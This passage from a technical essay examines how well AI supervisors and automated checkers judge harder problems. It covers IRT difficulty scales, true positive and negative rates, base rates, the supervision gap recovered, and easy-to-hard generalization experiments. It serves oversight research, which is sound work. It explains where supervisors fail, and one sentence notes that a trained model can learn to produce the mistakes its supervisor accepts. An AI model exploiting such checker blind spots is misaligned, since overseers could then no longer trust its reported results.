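and every prediction is the same as before. Difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so a trend in supervision quality that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. The usual version has the convenience that equal differences correspond to equal ratios of odds. That is a good reason to use it for describing how often solvers succeed, but it gives no assurance that a supervisor's accuracy will fall in a straight line against it.

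The model also assumes that one ability is enough to explain a system's results. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) supports this for general capabilities, reporting that estimated abilities on most of the benchmarks (standard tests) used in pre-training research are strongly aligned. For safety, however, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted IRT models to 192 language models' results on eight benchmarks and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A question can be hard on one of these factors and easy on another, so a single difficulty score would mix the three together.

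### Questions that nobody answers correctly

The Rasch model has particular trouble with the hardest questions on a test. Its parameters are often estimated by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the values that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose three AI models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 all get a question wrong. The probability of that result is 82% if the question's difficulty is 4, 97% if it is 6 and 99.95% if it is 10. The probability keeps rising with difficulty, so no finite difficulty is the best estimate. For the same reason, people with perfect scores have no finite ability estimate, and Perline and colleagues had to leave eight of them out of their analysis.

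Bayesian methods do give a finite difficulty estimate, because they combine the answers with a *prior*, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible before anyone has answered. Kordi and colleagues used such a method. For the question that all three models got wrong, a bell-curve prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 makes 1.3 the most probable difficulty. With a standard deviation of 3, the most probable difficulty is 3.2. The models' answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

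Like pass rates, the estimate assigns the same difficulty to two questions if exactly the same models get them wrong. Testing stronger models later can reveal a difference in difficulty, but only if someone knows the correct answers.

### Joining tests of different difficulty

One test rarely covers a wide enough range, since very able answerers get everything right and weak ones get everything wrong. Test designers therefore combine several tests into one scale. Each test has its own arbitrary zero, so designers align the tests using questions that appear in more than one test or answerers who take more than one.

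Suppose an easy test and a hard test share ten questions, whose average difficulty is 1.5 on the easy test's scale and −0.5 on the hard test's scale. Adding 2 to every difficulty in the hard test puts all the questions on one scale. A group that answers both tests can also link the scales. If its average ability is 2.5 on the easy test's scale and 0.5 on the hard test's scale, the shift is again 2. If the scales have different units, the test designers also have to stretch or compress one of the scales.

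AI models are convenient shared answerers because the same model can take any number of tests. But the model's ability has to suit both tests. If it gets every question right on the easy test and every question wrong on the hard one, its results show that the second test is harder but not how much harder.

Errors build up along a chain of tests. If each link has a standard error of 0.2 units and the errors are independent, four links give a standard error of $0.2 \times \sqrt{4} = 0.4$. Errors in the same direction add up faster, and could arise if models had seen many questions from the older tests during training, which would make each older test look too easy compared with the next one. Four links that are each 0.2 too large give a total error of 0.8, enough to make a question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly look like one it has a 31% chance of answering correctly.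 Errors in the size of the units multiply, so stretching the scale by 10% too much at each of four links makes the units at the far end 46% too large.

### A common scale for AI benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 AI benchmarks through the models that had taken more than one of them. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, which fill less than a fifth of the full table of models and benchmarks. Individual answers weren't available for many of the benchmarks, so they worked with average scores and used the formula

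$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks is spread. They estimated all of these together instead of adding one link at a time. A joint estimate uses the data more efficiently, but the distance between the easiest and hardest benchmarks still depends on the ones in between.

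The data don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both with WinoGrande, an old and easy test of common-sense reasoning, by giving it difficulty 0 and $\alpha = 1$. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the results very little.

The joint scale offers some support for measuring solving time by its logarithm. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Capability on the joint scale rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). On the fitted line, each quadrupling of the time horizon corresponds to about 0.38 units of capability, whether it starts from a minute or an hour. This evidence doesn't depend on any trend in supervision, but it concerns the overall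 capability of solvers and covers only task lengths that METR has been able to measure.

The units depend on the S-shaped formula. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the fit was practically the same, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864. But the two formulas imply quite different distances near the ends of a benchmark, so they can give different estimates of how far apart the strongest models are. Improving from 90% to 99% takes slightly more capability than improving from 50% to 90% on the S-curve, but less than a quarter as much on the straight line.

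This scale is also least certain at the hard end. Few models had done well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lay on the flat bottom of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how difficult these benchmarks are. Giving each model a single number also left out some differences between models. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

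New benchmarks can extend this scale upwards only while somebody can mark the answers. Beyond that point, researchers would have to predict a problem's place on the scale, and any error in that prediction would carry over into the forecast of supervision quality.

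## Which measure of supervision quality is extrapolated

A forecast also requires a measure of supervision quality to plot against difficulty. The invented example used the share of correct verdicts. Other measures of the same supervisor could have stayed level or fallen much faster over the same problems. Which measure a developer should forecast depends on what the verdicts are for.

### Two kinds of mistake

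A supervisor that gives yes-or-no verdicts can go wrong by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{2}.$$

A supervisor that accepts everything has a TPR of 100%, a TNR of 0% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. But if the solver is right 90% of the time, 90% of this supervisor's verdicts are correct. Balanced accuracy keeps the solver's success rate from inflating the supervisor's score.

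The average still leaves out which kind of mistake the supervisor makes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models. In one of them, a language model judging competition mathematics accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. In another, a reward model accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Their balanced accuracies are close, at 75% and 79%. But suppose each judged a solver that is right one time in five. Of the answers the language model accepted, 38% would be correct, against 88% for the reward model. (The comparison probably flatters the reward model, because researchers had made its wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot.)

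Balanced accuracy is a better guide when the verdicts serve as a training signal. If the supervisor's errors are random, the strength of that signal is proportional to the *Youden index*, TPR + TNR − 1, which is balanced accuracy on a different scale. Training should still move the model in the right direction if the index is above zero, but more slowly as the index falls. The kind of error also matters somewhat, even at the same index. In a programming experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with an index of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 for error-free training. Real errors are often not random, and a model can learn to produce the mistakes that its supervisor accepts.

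### How the two rates respond to difficulty

The most detailed evidence on how each rate changes comes from an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which separated the effect of problem difficulty from that of solver strength. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. For each problem, every model judged eight answers from each of the 15 solvers, four correct and four wrong where the solver had produced enough of both. The judging model saw the solution but not the correct answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

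The researchers sorted the problems by average pass rate and split them into four equal groups. The TPR fell on harder problems in all three subjects and for every model family. Gupta and Joshi report that supervisors rejected 0.6% of the correct answers in the easiest quarter and 49.0% in the hardest. The TNR followed no consistent pattern. A researcher would therefore forecast a collapse from the TPR but see no trend in the TNR. Balanced accuracy would fall about half as fast as the TPR because it averages the falling TPR with a level TNR.

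There are two reasons not to rely on the TNR staying level. First, weak solvers produce most of the wrong answers to easy problems, while strong solvers contribute more of the wrong answers to hard ones, so the overall TNR doesn't show what would happen with one fixed solver. Second, when Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two models that reason at length before answering, the TNR fell on harder problems too. Those two work more like today's strongest models than the original 15 do.

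The TPR is difficult to estimate precisely on the hardest checkable problems, because solvers produce few correct answers to them. If they produce only ten and the supervisor accepts five, the estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. These imprecise estimates are the closest to the limit of what humans can check, so they have the most influence on where an extrapolated curve goes.

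### Stronger solvers and stronger supervisors

The TNR did fall sharply as the solver got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep difficulty from distorting the comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every solver had made at least one mistake. They also had another model search nearly 100,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers, and found that these defects became rarer as solvers got stronger. A strong solver may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so the supervisor sees an otherwise sound argument for a false conclusion.

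Even if the TNR doesn't change with problem difficulty, it could still drop from 68% to 17% when a developer switches to a stronger solver.

Stronger supervisors had higher balanced accuracy, but how much higher depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems that the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the supervisor's ability to solve them. On problems that they solved 10% to 30% of the time, it levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and hardly rose in the other two subjects. On easy problems, it rose steadily until the supervisor's pass rate reached about 90%, and then much faster.

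The plateau on hard problems may only reflect which models were in the study, rather than a limit on what better supervisors can do. Zhou and colleagues point out that even their best models solved at most about 60% of those problems, and they suggest that checking becomes reliable above some higher level of ability. A model from 2026 might be well past that level. Still, given the plateau, we can't assume that the steady improvement on medium problems carries over to harder ones.

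### Checking by solving

The TPR may fall with difficulty, while the TNR doesn't, partly because of how supervisors check solutions. Zhou and colleagues noticed that supervisors tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the solver's, as GPT-4o did with the coloured balls. On harder problems the supervisor's answer is more often wrong, so it rejects more correct solutions for disagreeing with it. Among GPT-4o's wrong rejections on hard problems, 39.1% contained a mistake of this kind. Most of the wrong rejections therefore remain unexplained, unless the smaller model that searched for the mistakes missed many of them.

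The same habit can keep the TNR high even when the supervisor's own answers are wrong. On an open-ended problem, the supervisor's wrong answer will usually differ from the solver's wrong answer, so the supervisor rejects the solution without having found the error. A supervisor that never solves the problem correctly rejects nearly everything, so its TNR is close to 100% and its TPR is close to zero.

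Multiple-choice questions make matters worse, because two wrong answers often coincide. With three options, a supervisor that always picks a wrong answer rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong answers by chance, because they match its own. Its balanced accuracy is 25%, where random guessing would score 50%. Zhou and colleagues use this calculation to explain why some supervisors scored below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions. The number of answer options can therefore change the trend, even though it is unrelated to the supervisor's ability.

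Proofs usually have no final answer to compare. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads, most of which ask for a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions, and experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of them. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier wrong step.

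Each of the three models then judged the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This result makes Pandit and colleagues somewhat optimistic that supervisors may not need to be as powerful as the solvers they check.

The comparison is a weak test, however. Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution and gets six steps right. If it then accepts every step when checking, it judges six correctly, which matches its score as a solver. If it rejects one of the four wrong steps and accepts the rest, it judges seven correctly and counts as verifying better than it solved, even though it missed three errors. Checking steps was usually easier than producing them in this sense, which is much weaker than being able to certify a proof.

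The results for all 29 supervisors are less encouraging. The weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary average and the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, and these two means together determine the rates. Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 10% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about as many correct steps and rejected 44% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 was much better, with both rates above 78%. About 61% of Llama's verdicts were right even though it missed nine out of ten errors, because 58% of the steps were correct and it accepted nearly all of those.

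Supervisors mostly erred by rejecting correct work on hard problems with short answers, and by accepting wrong work on olympiad proofs. One likely reason is that a supervisor can notice when a wrong final answer differs from its own, but can easily miss a gap in a proof. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. An expert objected, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step. Another likely reason is that the solvers were strong. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught mistakes most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' findings.

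Whatever the explanation, someone who had measured only short-answer problems would have forecast the wrong kind of failure for proofs. Work that people can't check is more likely to resemble the proofs than the short-answer problems.

### Constant supervision, less reliable answers

Even if both rates stayed exactly the same at every level of difficulty, the answers that the supervisor accepts could become much less reliable. The reason is that harder problems leave the solver with fewer correct answers to accept. If $b$ is the share of the solver's answers that are correct (the *base rate*), the share of accepted answers that are correct is

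$$\frac{b \times \text{TPR}}{b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b)(1-\text{TNR})}.$$

If a solver is right 80% of the time, a supervisor with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 that checks 100 of its answers accepts 72 of the 80 correct ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are correct. If the solver is right only 20% of the time, the same supervisor accepts 18 of the 20 correct answers and 16 of the 80 wrong ones, so 53% of the accepted answers are correct.

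| Solver's answers that are correct | Balanced accuracy | Verdicts that are correct | Accepted answers that are correct | Improvement over the solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 88% | 95% | 15 points |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 82% | 32 points |
| 20% | 85% | 82% | 53% | 33 points |
| 10% | 85% | 81% | 33% | 23 points |

The supervisor is equally good in every row, but the columns show different trends. Balanced accuracy stays constant, the share of correct verdicts falls slowly, the reliability of accepted answers falls sharply, and the improvement over the solver alone rises and then falls.

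Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the quantity in the last column *verifier gain*. It is the oversight gain, relative to the unsupervised solver, from drawing new answers until the supervisor accepts one. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and concluded that the accuracy of a supervisor's verdicts doesn't reliably predict this gain. For instance, when models judged their own answers, their verdicts were more accurate on benchmarks that were easier to solve, but the gain was essentially unrelated to how easy a benchmark was.

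A straight line also forecasts the reliability of accepted answers poorly. In the table, the solver's success falls by 30 points from the first row to the second and again from the second to the third. Reliability falls by 13 points from the first row to the second, so a straight line would forecast 69% for the third. The true figure is 53%, which makes the forecast 16 points too high even though nothing unexpected happened to the supervisor or the solver.

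When the solver is right only 20% of the time, a supervisor with a TPR of 0.9 would need to reject nearly 99% of wrong answers, instead of 80%, for 95% of the answers it accepts to be correct. Raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 increases the share of accepted answers that are correct only from 53% to 56%, whereas raising the TNR from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it to 69%. Each change adds five points to balanced accuracy.

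The base rate also depends on whether the supervisor judges single steps or whole solutions. In *Hard2Verify*, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. If a supervisor judged those solutions with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, about one in five of the solutions it accepted would be correct.

The same calculation shows that the forecast in the invented example could be accurate even if most of the accepted answers were wrong. Suppose 70% of verdicts on the two-day problems are correct, as forecast, the solver is right on 10% of the problems, and the TPR is 0.9. The TNR must then be about 0.68, and fewer than a quarter of the accepted answers are correct. A supervisor that rejected every answer would do better on the forecast measure, since 90% of its verdicts would be correct.

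### Estimating the base rate without the answers

Nobody can look up the base rate on uncheckable problems, but the share of answers that the supervisor accepts is easy to observe, and it depends on the base rate:

$$\text{share accepted} = b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b)(1-\text{TNR}).$$

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) build on a relation of this form. They estimate how often a model fails by combining many verdicts from an automated judge with a few human labels, which they need to learn the judge's error rates.

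Beyond the boundary there are no such labels, so the error rates must be extrapolated, and the estimate is very sensitive to them. Suppose the supervisor accepts 34% of the answers. With a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, the solver must be right 20% of the time, and 53% of the accepted answers are correct. If the TNR has fallen to 0.7, the solver is right only 7% of the time, and 18% of the accepted answers are correct. At a TNR of 0.66, the supervisor would accept 34% of the answers even if all of them were wrong. A 14-point error in the forecast TNR can therefore make a worthless filter look useful, and the observed acceptance rate would not reveal the error.

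Shen and colleagues also warn that a single pair of error rates combines problems of different difficulty. Averaging over a whole benchmark can hide most of a decline in the TPR, because most correct answers come from the easy problems. For example, a benchmark might have equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and a solver might get 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. If the supervisor accepts 99.4% of correct answers to the easy problems and 51% of those to the hard ones, as in the easiest and hardest quarters of Zhou and colleagues' problems, its overall TPR is 90%. A developer who extrapolated from that 90% to still harder problems would start almost 40 points above the supervisor's TPR on the hard ones.

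It is safer to forecast the TPR, the TNR and the solver's success rate separately and then combine them. This requires three extrapolations instead of one, each with its own uncertainty, but it at least shows which of them the conclusion depends on.

### Ratios of gains

When the supervision consists of labelled examples to train on, there may be no verdicts to count. Researchers can instead train a model on easy problems and see how well it does on hard ones. Hase and colleagues measure the result by the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR), which compares it with training on hard problems directly:

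$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}.$$

All three terms are scores on the same hard test problems. "Easy" and "hard" are the scores after training on easy and hard data, and "none" is the score without such training. If "easy" is 68, "hard" is 70 and "none" is 60, the SGR is (68 − 60)/(70 − 60), or 80%, which means that training on easy data gave 80% of the improvement that training on hard data did.

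The ratio is attractive because it seems to put different tasks on a common scale, but it becomes unstable when the gap in the denominator is small. Scores of 42, 43 and 40 give an SGR of 67%. If the first score were one point lower, the SGR would be 33%, and if it were one point higher, 100%. In the earlier case, a one-point change would move the SGR only to 70% or 90%. One-point errors are common. On a 500-question test, a score of 42% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, although some of the error cancels when all the models answer the same questions.

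Gorbett and Jana (2026) had this problem with a ratio of the same form in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. They used the probability one model assigned to another's answers to decide which questions to pass to the stronger of the two, and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the models this recovered. They left pairs with small gaps out of their averages because the small denominators made the results unstable. For one pair, with accuracies of 54% and 61%, the ratio was about 116%. The ratio can exceed 100% because a stronger model can get questions wrong that a weaker one gets right, but with a seven-point gap, one point of accuracy changes the ratio by about 14 percentage points.

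This instability is likely to be worst on the hardest problems, where extrapolation needs the most precision. If problems become so hard that even training on hard data barely helps, all three scores converge and the denominator shrinks towards zero. Scatter in the SGR values could then look like a sudden break, or hide one.

The SGR can also stay high when easy data helps little. Between the two examples, it falls only from 80% to 67%, while the improvement from easy data shrinks from eight points to two. The SGR can rise without easy data becoming more useful if the score after hard training drops. Labels for very hard problems contain more mistakes, and if those mistakes cut that score from 70 to 65 in the first example, the SGR doubles from 80% to 160%.

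Nobody can compute an SGR beyond the human-checkable boundary, because it requires correct labels for hard problems, both for training and for testing. One could extrapolate the ratio, but the forecast would be hard to use. An SGR of 80% on uncheckable problems would mean that easy data brings 80% of the improvement that hard data would have brought, but without hard data nobody can measure whether the improvement from hard data would be 20 points or one.

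## What happens when supervision comes from easier problems

People can label easy problems reliably, so a developer could train a model on those labels alone and hope that it also improves on problems nobody can label. Researchers test this using problems with known answers, training a model on the easier ones and using the labels of the harder ones only to grade it. If the benefit changed steadily as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems grew, researchers could extrapolate the trend to problems people can't check. Four experiments from 2023 to 2025 led to conflicting conclusions about whether such a trend exists, and later work explains part of the conflict.

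### Nearly as good as hard data

Hase and colleagues reported the most optimistic result in 2024. They worked mainly with Llama-2-70b. In most runs they put only eight or ten solved examples before the test question, and in others they usually trained on 160. The examples were easy in some runs and hard in others, but the test questions were always hard. The supervision gap recovered (SGR), which is the gain from easy data as a share of the gain from hard data, was between 70% and 100%. The table gives their estimates for examples placed in the prompt. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

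| Data set and difficulty measure | Hard test questions | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 1,588 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC, expert rating | 1,588 | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC, kind of thinking required | 1,588 | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU, high school or college | 603 | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 427 | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 333 | 79% | 19% to 139% |

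Outside ARC, the intervals are too wide to conclude much about any one data set from the 70–100% range. The StrategyQA result, for example, is consistent with easy examples being anything from useless to much better than hard ones. The consistency across data sets is more persuasive than any single row. Model size made little difference, since the SGR on MMLU was near 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

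Easy data can even be better than hard data when the hard labels are unreliable. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy data gave higher accuracy on hard MMLU questions than training on the hard data. Label errors become more common near the limit of what humans can check, so the advantage of easy data could be largest there.

Ten high-school questions can't teach a model much college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the model learned the physics in pretraining, and that easy examples elicit this knowledge regardless of how hard the test question is. The model may already represent whether a statement is true, and the examples may lead it to answer accordingly. On GSM8K, accuracy over questions of all difficulties rose from 4.8% without examples to 56.2% with eight worked ones, so the model must already have had most of the ability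 to solve these problems.

A simpler explanation is that the examples only show the model what an answer should look like. Hase and colleagues tested this with trivially simple questions in the right format and found that accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were. That counts against the simpler explanation, but it's also a problem for the elicitation hypothesis, because it means that what the examples elicit can't be completely independent of their difficulty.

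Other work supports the idea that the model already has the knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no outside labels and reports that it matches or exceeds human supervision on various tasks. If a model can do that well without labels, it may not need to learn anything from labels on easy problems.

It is less clear that easy labels elicit the truth rather than something that resembles it. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to judge solutions to GSM8K problems. Like their other methods, the probe did worse on data with complications such as a conspicuous but irrelevant feature. In a data set of politicians' statements, most of the methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even with a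 prompt about factual accuracy. If truth and another feature differ only on harder problems, labels for easy problems can't show which of the two a method has picked up.

Elicitation also can't supply a skill the model lacks. *POPE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with 256 easy ones. Adding the easy problems sped up early progress, but the share of hard problems the model could solve within 32 attempts then levelled off lower than with hard problems alone. The model received correct rewards for the hard problems in both cases, so the experiment doesn't test supervision from easy problems alone. It does show that practice on easy problems doesn't necessarily help a model find solutions it rarely finds by itself.

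### When the gap widens

High school and college questions are fairly close in difficulty, so Hase and colleagues also tried much easier examples. Llama-2-70b's SGR on college questions was 74% when the examples were eighth-grade science questions from ARC, and 57% when they were third-grade questions.

The drop from 74% to 57% may be small in absolute terms. Over all the MMLU questions in the study, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. If hard examples produced a similar gain on the college questions, the drop amounts to about 1.5 percentage points, or nine questions out of 603. Hase and colleagues saw some decline with other training methods too, so it probably isn't pure chance, but two measurements this uncertain can't establish the shape of a trend.

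The test also varies the wrong thing for studying extrapolation, because it makes the training examples easier while keeping the hard questions fixed. For a developer working on problems humans can't check, the target problems get harder while the best available labeled examples stay the same.

A 2023 experiment by OpenAI researchers comes closer to that situation. They fine-tuned GPT-4-family models to find the first move in chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates puzzles as if they were players. A puzzle gains points when someone fails to solve it and loses them when someone succeeds. These ratings measure difficulty for humans, but they have a unit, as Rasch difficulties do. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1200 would solve a puzzle rated 2000 only about 1% of the time.

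The researchers trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff that ranged from 800 to 1300. The models generally improved on puzzles well above the cutoff, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before the training, or slightly worse. Average accuracy over all the test puzzles still went up, so a developer looking only at the average would have thought the training had worked. The models had seen games between fairly strong players in pretraining, and practice on beginners' puzzles may have made them worse at using what they had learned from those games.

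Kordi and colleagues looked at many more combinations in 2025, using seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and the IRT tenths of six data sets. They trained each model on one tenth, tested it on the other nine, and compared the results with the model's accuracy before training.

The gains were mostly in the tenths closest in difficulty to the training data, and they shrank and eventually turned into losses as the gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, training Qwen2.5-14B on the easiest tenth improved its results on nearby questions, but the benefit faded quickly from the sixth tenth upwards. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks chosen because language models found them hard, training on the hardest questions also made the model worse at easy ones. On ARC, scores barely changed at any difficulty. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across difficulties, but the Llama models mostly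 didn't.

Many individual results are imprecise. A tenth of ARC contains only 117 questions, so a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost five points. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appears in different models and data sets.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found something similar with another kind of supervision, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own answers. Students trained only on very easy or only on very hard mathematics generally did worse than students trained on a mixture.

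### Training the supervisor on easy problems

A developer can train a supervisor, rather than the solver, on easy problems and use it to judge solutions to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* with MATH, a dataset of competition problems in five difficulty levels. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. Of the four designs, this is the closest to the inference from checkable to uncheckable problems, because the supervisor has to judge solutions to problems harder than any in its labeled training data.

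The simplest use of the reward model is to choose among a solver's answers. In *weighted voting*, each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the reward model's score. Suppose four solutions give the answer 12 with scores of 0.2 each, and three give 15 with scores of 0.6 each. An ordinary vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.8 to 0.8. Weighted voting consistently beat ordinary voting, and by more on harder problems. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter solver reached 52.5% on a test of 500 problems from all levels. Solvers of the same size, also trained on easy problems, had scored between 43% and 46% with ordinary voting over 256 solutions.

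The result carried over to programming. Sun and colleagues trained a solver and a reward model on introductory problems and tested them on harder ones. On 300 interview-level problems, the solver's most likely program was fully correct for 18. Using the reward model to choose the best of 16 programs raised that number to 32. On 100 competition problems, the number rose from one to three, which is too few to show much.

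Using the reward model to train the solver worked less well on hard problems. The best 7-billion-parameter solver, trained without any labels above level 3, scored 34.0% on the 500 mathematics problems, slightly more than the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. The table shows the number of problems solved at each level, converted from percentages. PPO and iterative DPO are two algorithms for training on rewards.

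| Further training of the solver | Levels 1–3 (of 238) | Levels 4–5 (of 262) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 39 |
| PPO, easy problems, no reward model | 121 | 40 |
| PPO, all problems, with reward model | 128 | 42 |
| Iterative DPO, easy problems, with reward model | 128 | 42 |
| Iterative DPO, all problems, with reward model | 118 | 28 |

Nearly all the improvement was on easy problems. The best solvers answered 23 more of those than before, but only three more of the hard ones. With DPO, using the reward model to judge hard problems as well cut the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28.

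The difference probably arises because voting only uses the reward model to choose among answers the solver would have produced anyway, whereas training pushes the solver towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including wrong answers. The reward model could therefore be good enough for voting but not for training on problems of the same difficulty.

### Why the results disagree

The four experiments differ in almost every respect at once.

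| Experiment | Who determines difficulty | Difficulty groups | Training | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | People attempting the puzzles | Several easy cutoffs, one hard group | 25,000 to 50,000 puzzles | Same model before training |
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly people | Two or three | 8 to 320 examples | Untrained model and hard data |
| Sun and colleagues | People | Two | Reward models, then voting or reinforcement learning | Voting without a reward model, or training on all levels |
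| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of models | Ten | Five passes over about 75 to 1,200 questions | Same model before training |

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the difficulty measure, since human measures poorly predicted which questions were hard for models. In ARC, a third-grade question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving is in the hardest tenth for models, while an eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams is in the easiest tenth.

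A poor measure of difficulty makes transfer look better than it is. If the labels "easy" and "hard" had nothing to do with real difficulty, the two training sets would be equivalent random samples, and training on either would give the same expected gain. Measures based on models can have this problem too. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that labelling problems as hard from 8 to 16 attempts by a model gave an agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73, and projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts. The IRT rankings were much more stable and barely changed when Kordi and colleagues discarded three-quarters of the models.

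Still, the difficulty measure can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also got high SGRs when they measured difficulty by the loss of small models, and the chess experiment found no benefit on the hardest puzzles even though its difficulty ratings came from people. Difficulty for people also matters more for supervision, because it determines which problems people can label. If many problems are hard for models but easy for people, as the rolling ball example suggests, a developer can label those problems and train on them.

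The number of difficulty groups explains a little more of why the results differ. Averaging over two or three broad groups can hide a gain that shrinks as the difficulty gap widens, and Hase and colleagues saw signs of this once they compared third-grade with college questions. But ten groups don't necessarily cover a wider range than two. Kordi and colleagues took all their MATH problems from level 5, the hardest level by human rating, so even their easiest tenth came from that level, while Sun and colleagues trained on levels 1 to 3.

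The amount of training is a more plausible cause. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, and when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 160 examples, they made only about 12 small updates to a limited set of added weights. Kordi and colleagues updated every weight, roughly 50 to 750 times. The more a model trains on one level of difficulty, the more it can specialise in it and lose abilities it already had, which would explain how accuracy can fall below that of the untrained model. This explanation remains a conjecture. Hase and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 10 to 320 in one comparison, but they trained only a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, so the comparison can't show whether more fine-tuning erodes a model's abilities.

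There is better evidence that the *kind* of training matters. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models learned an arithmetic card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Models trained on answers alone got markedly worse on harder versions with more cards or larger grids. Training on worked reasoning consistently improved results on those versions.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several training methods on planning problems, measuring difficulty by the size of the graph that describes each problem. Training on small graphs helped on large ones with every method except ordinary fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning transferred best. In both cases the training changed while the tasks and difficulty scale stayed the same, so these comparisons can separate the effect of training from other explanations, which the four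 older experiments did not do.

This fits part of what Kordi and colleagues saw. Their training data for ARC and BBH contained only short answers, and transfer was weak. The GSM8K data contained worked solutions, and the Qwen models did transfer there. The Llama models mostly didn't, so worked solutions alone aren't enough for transfer.

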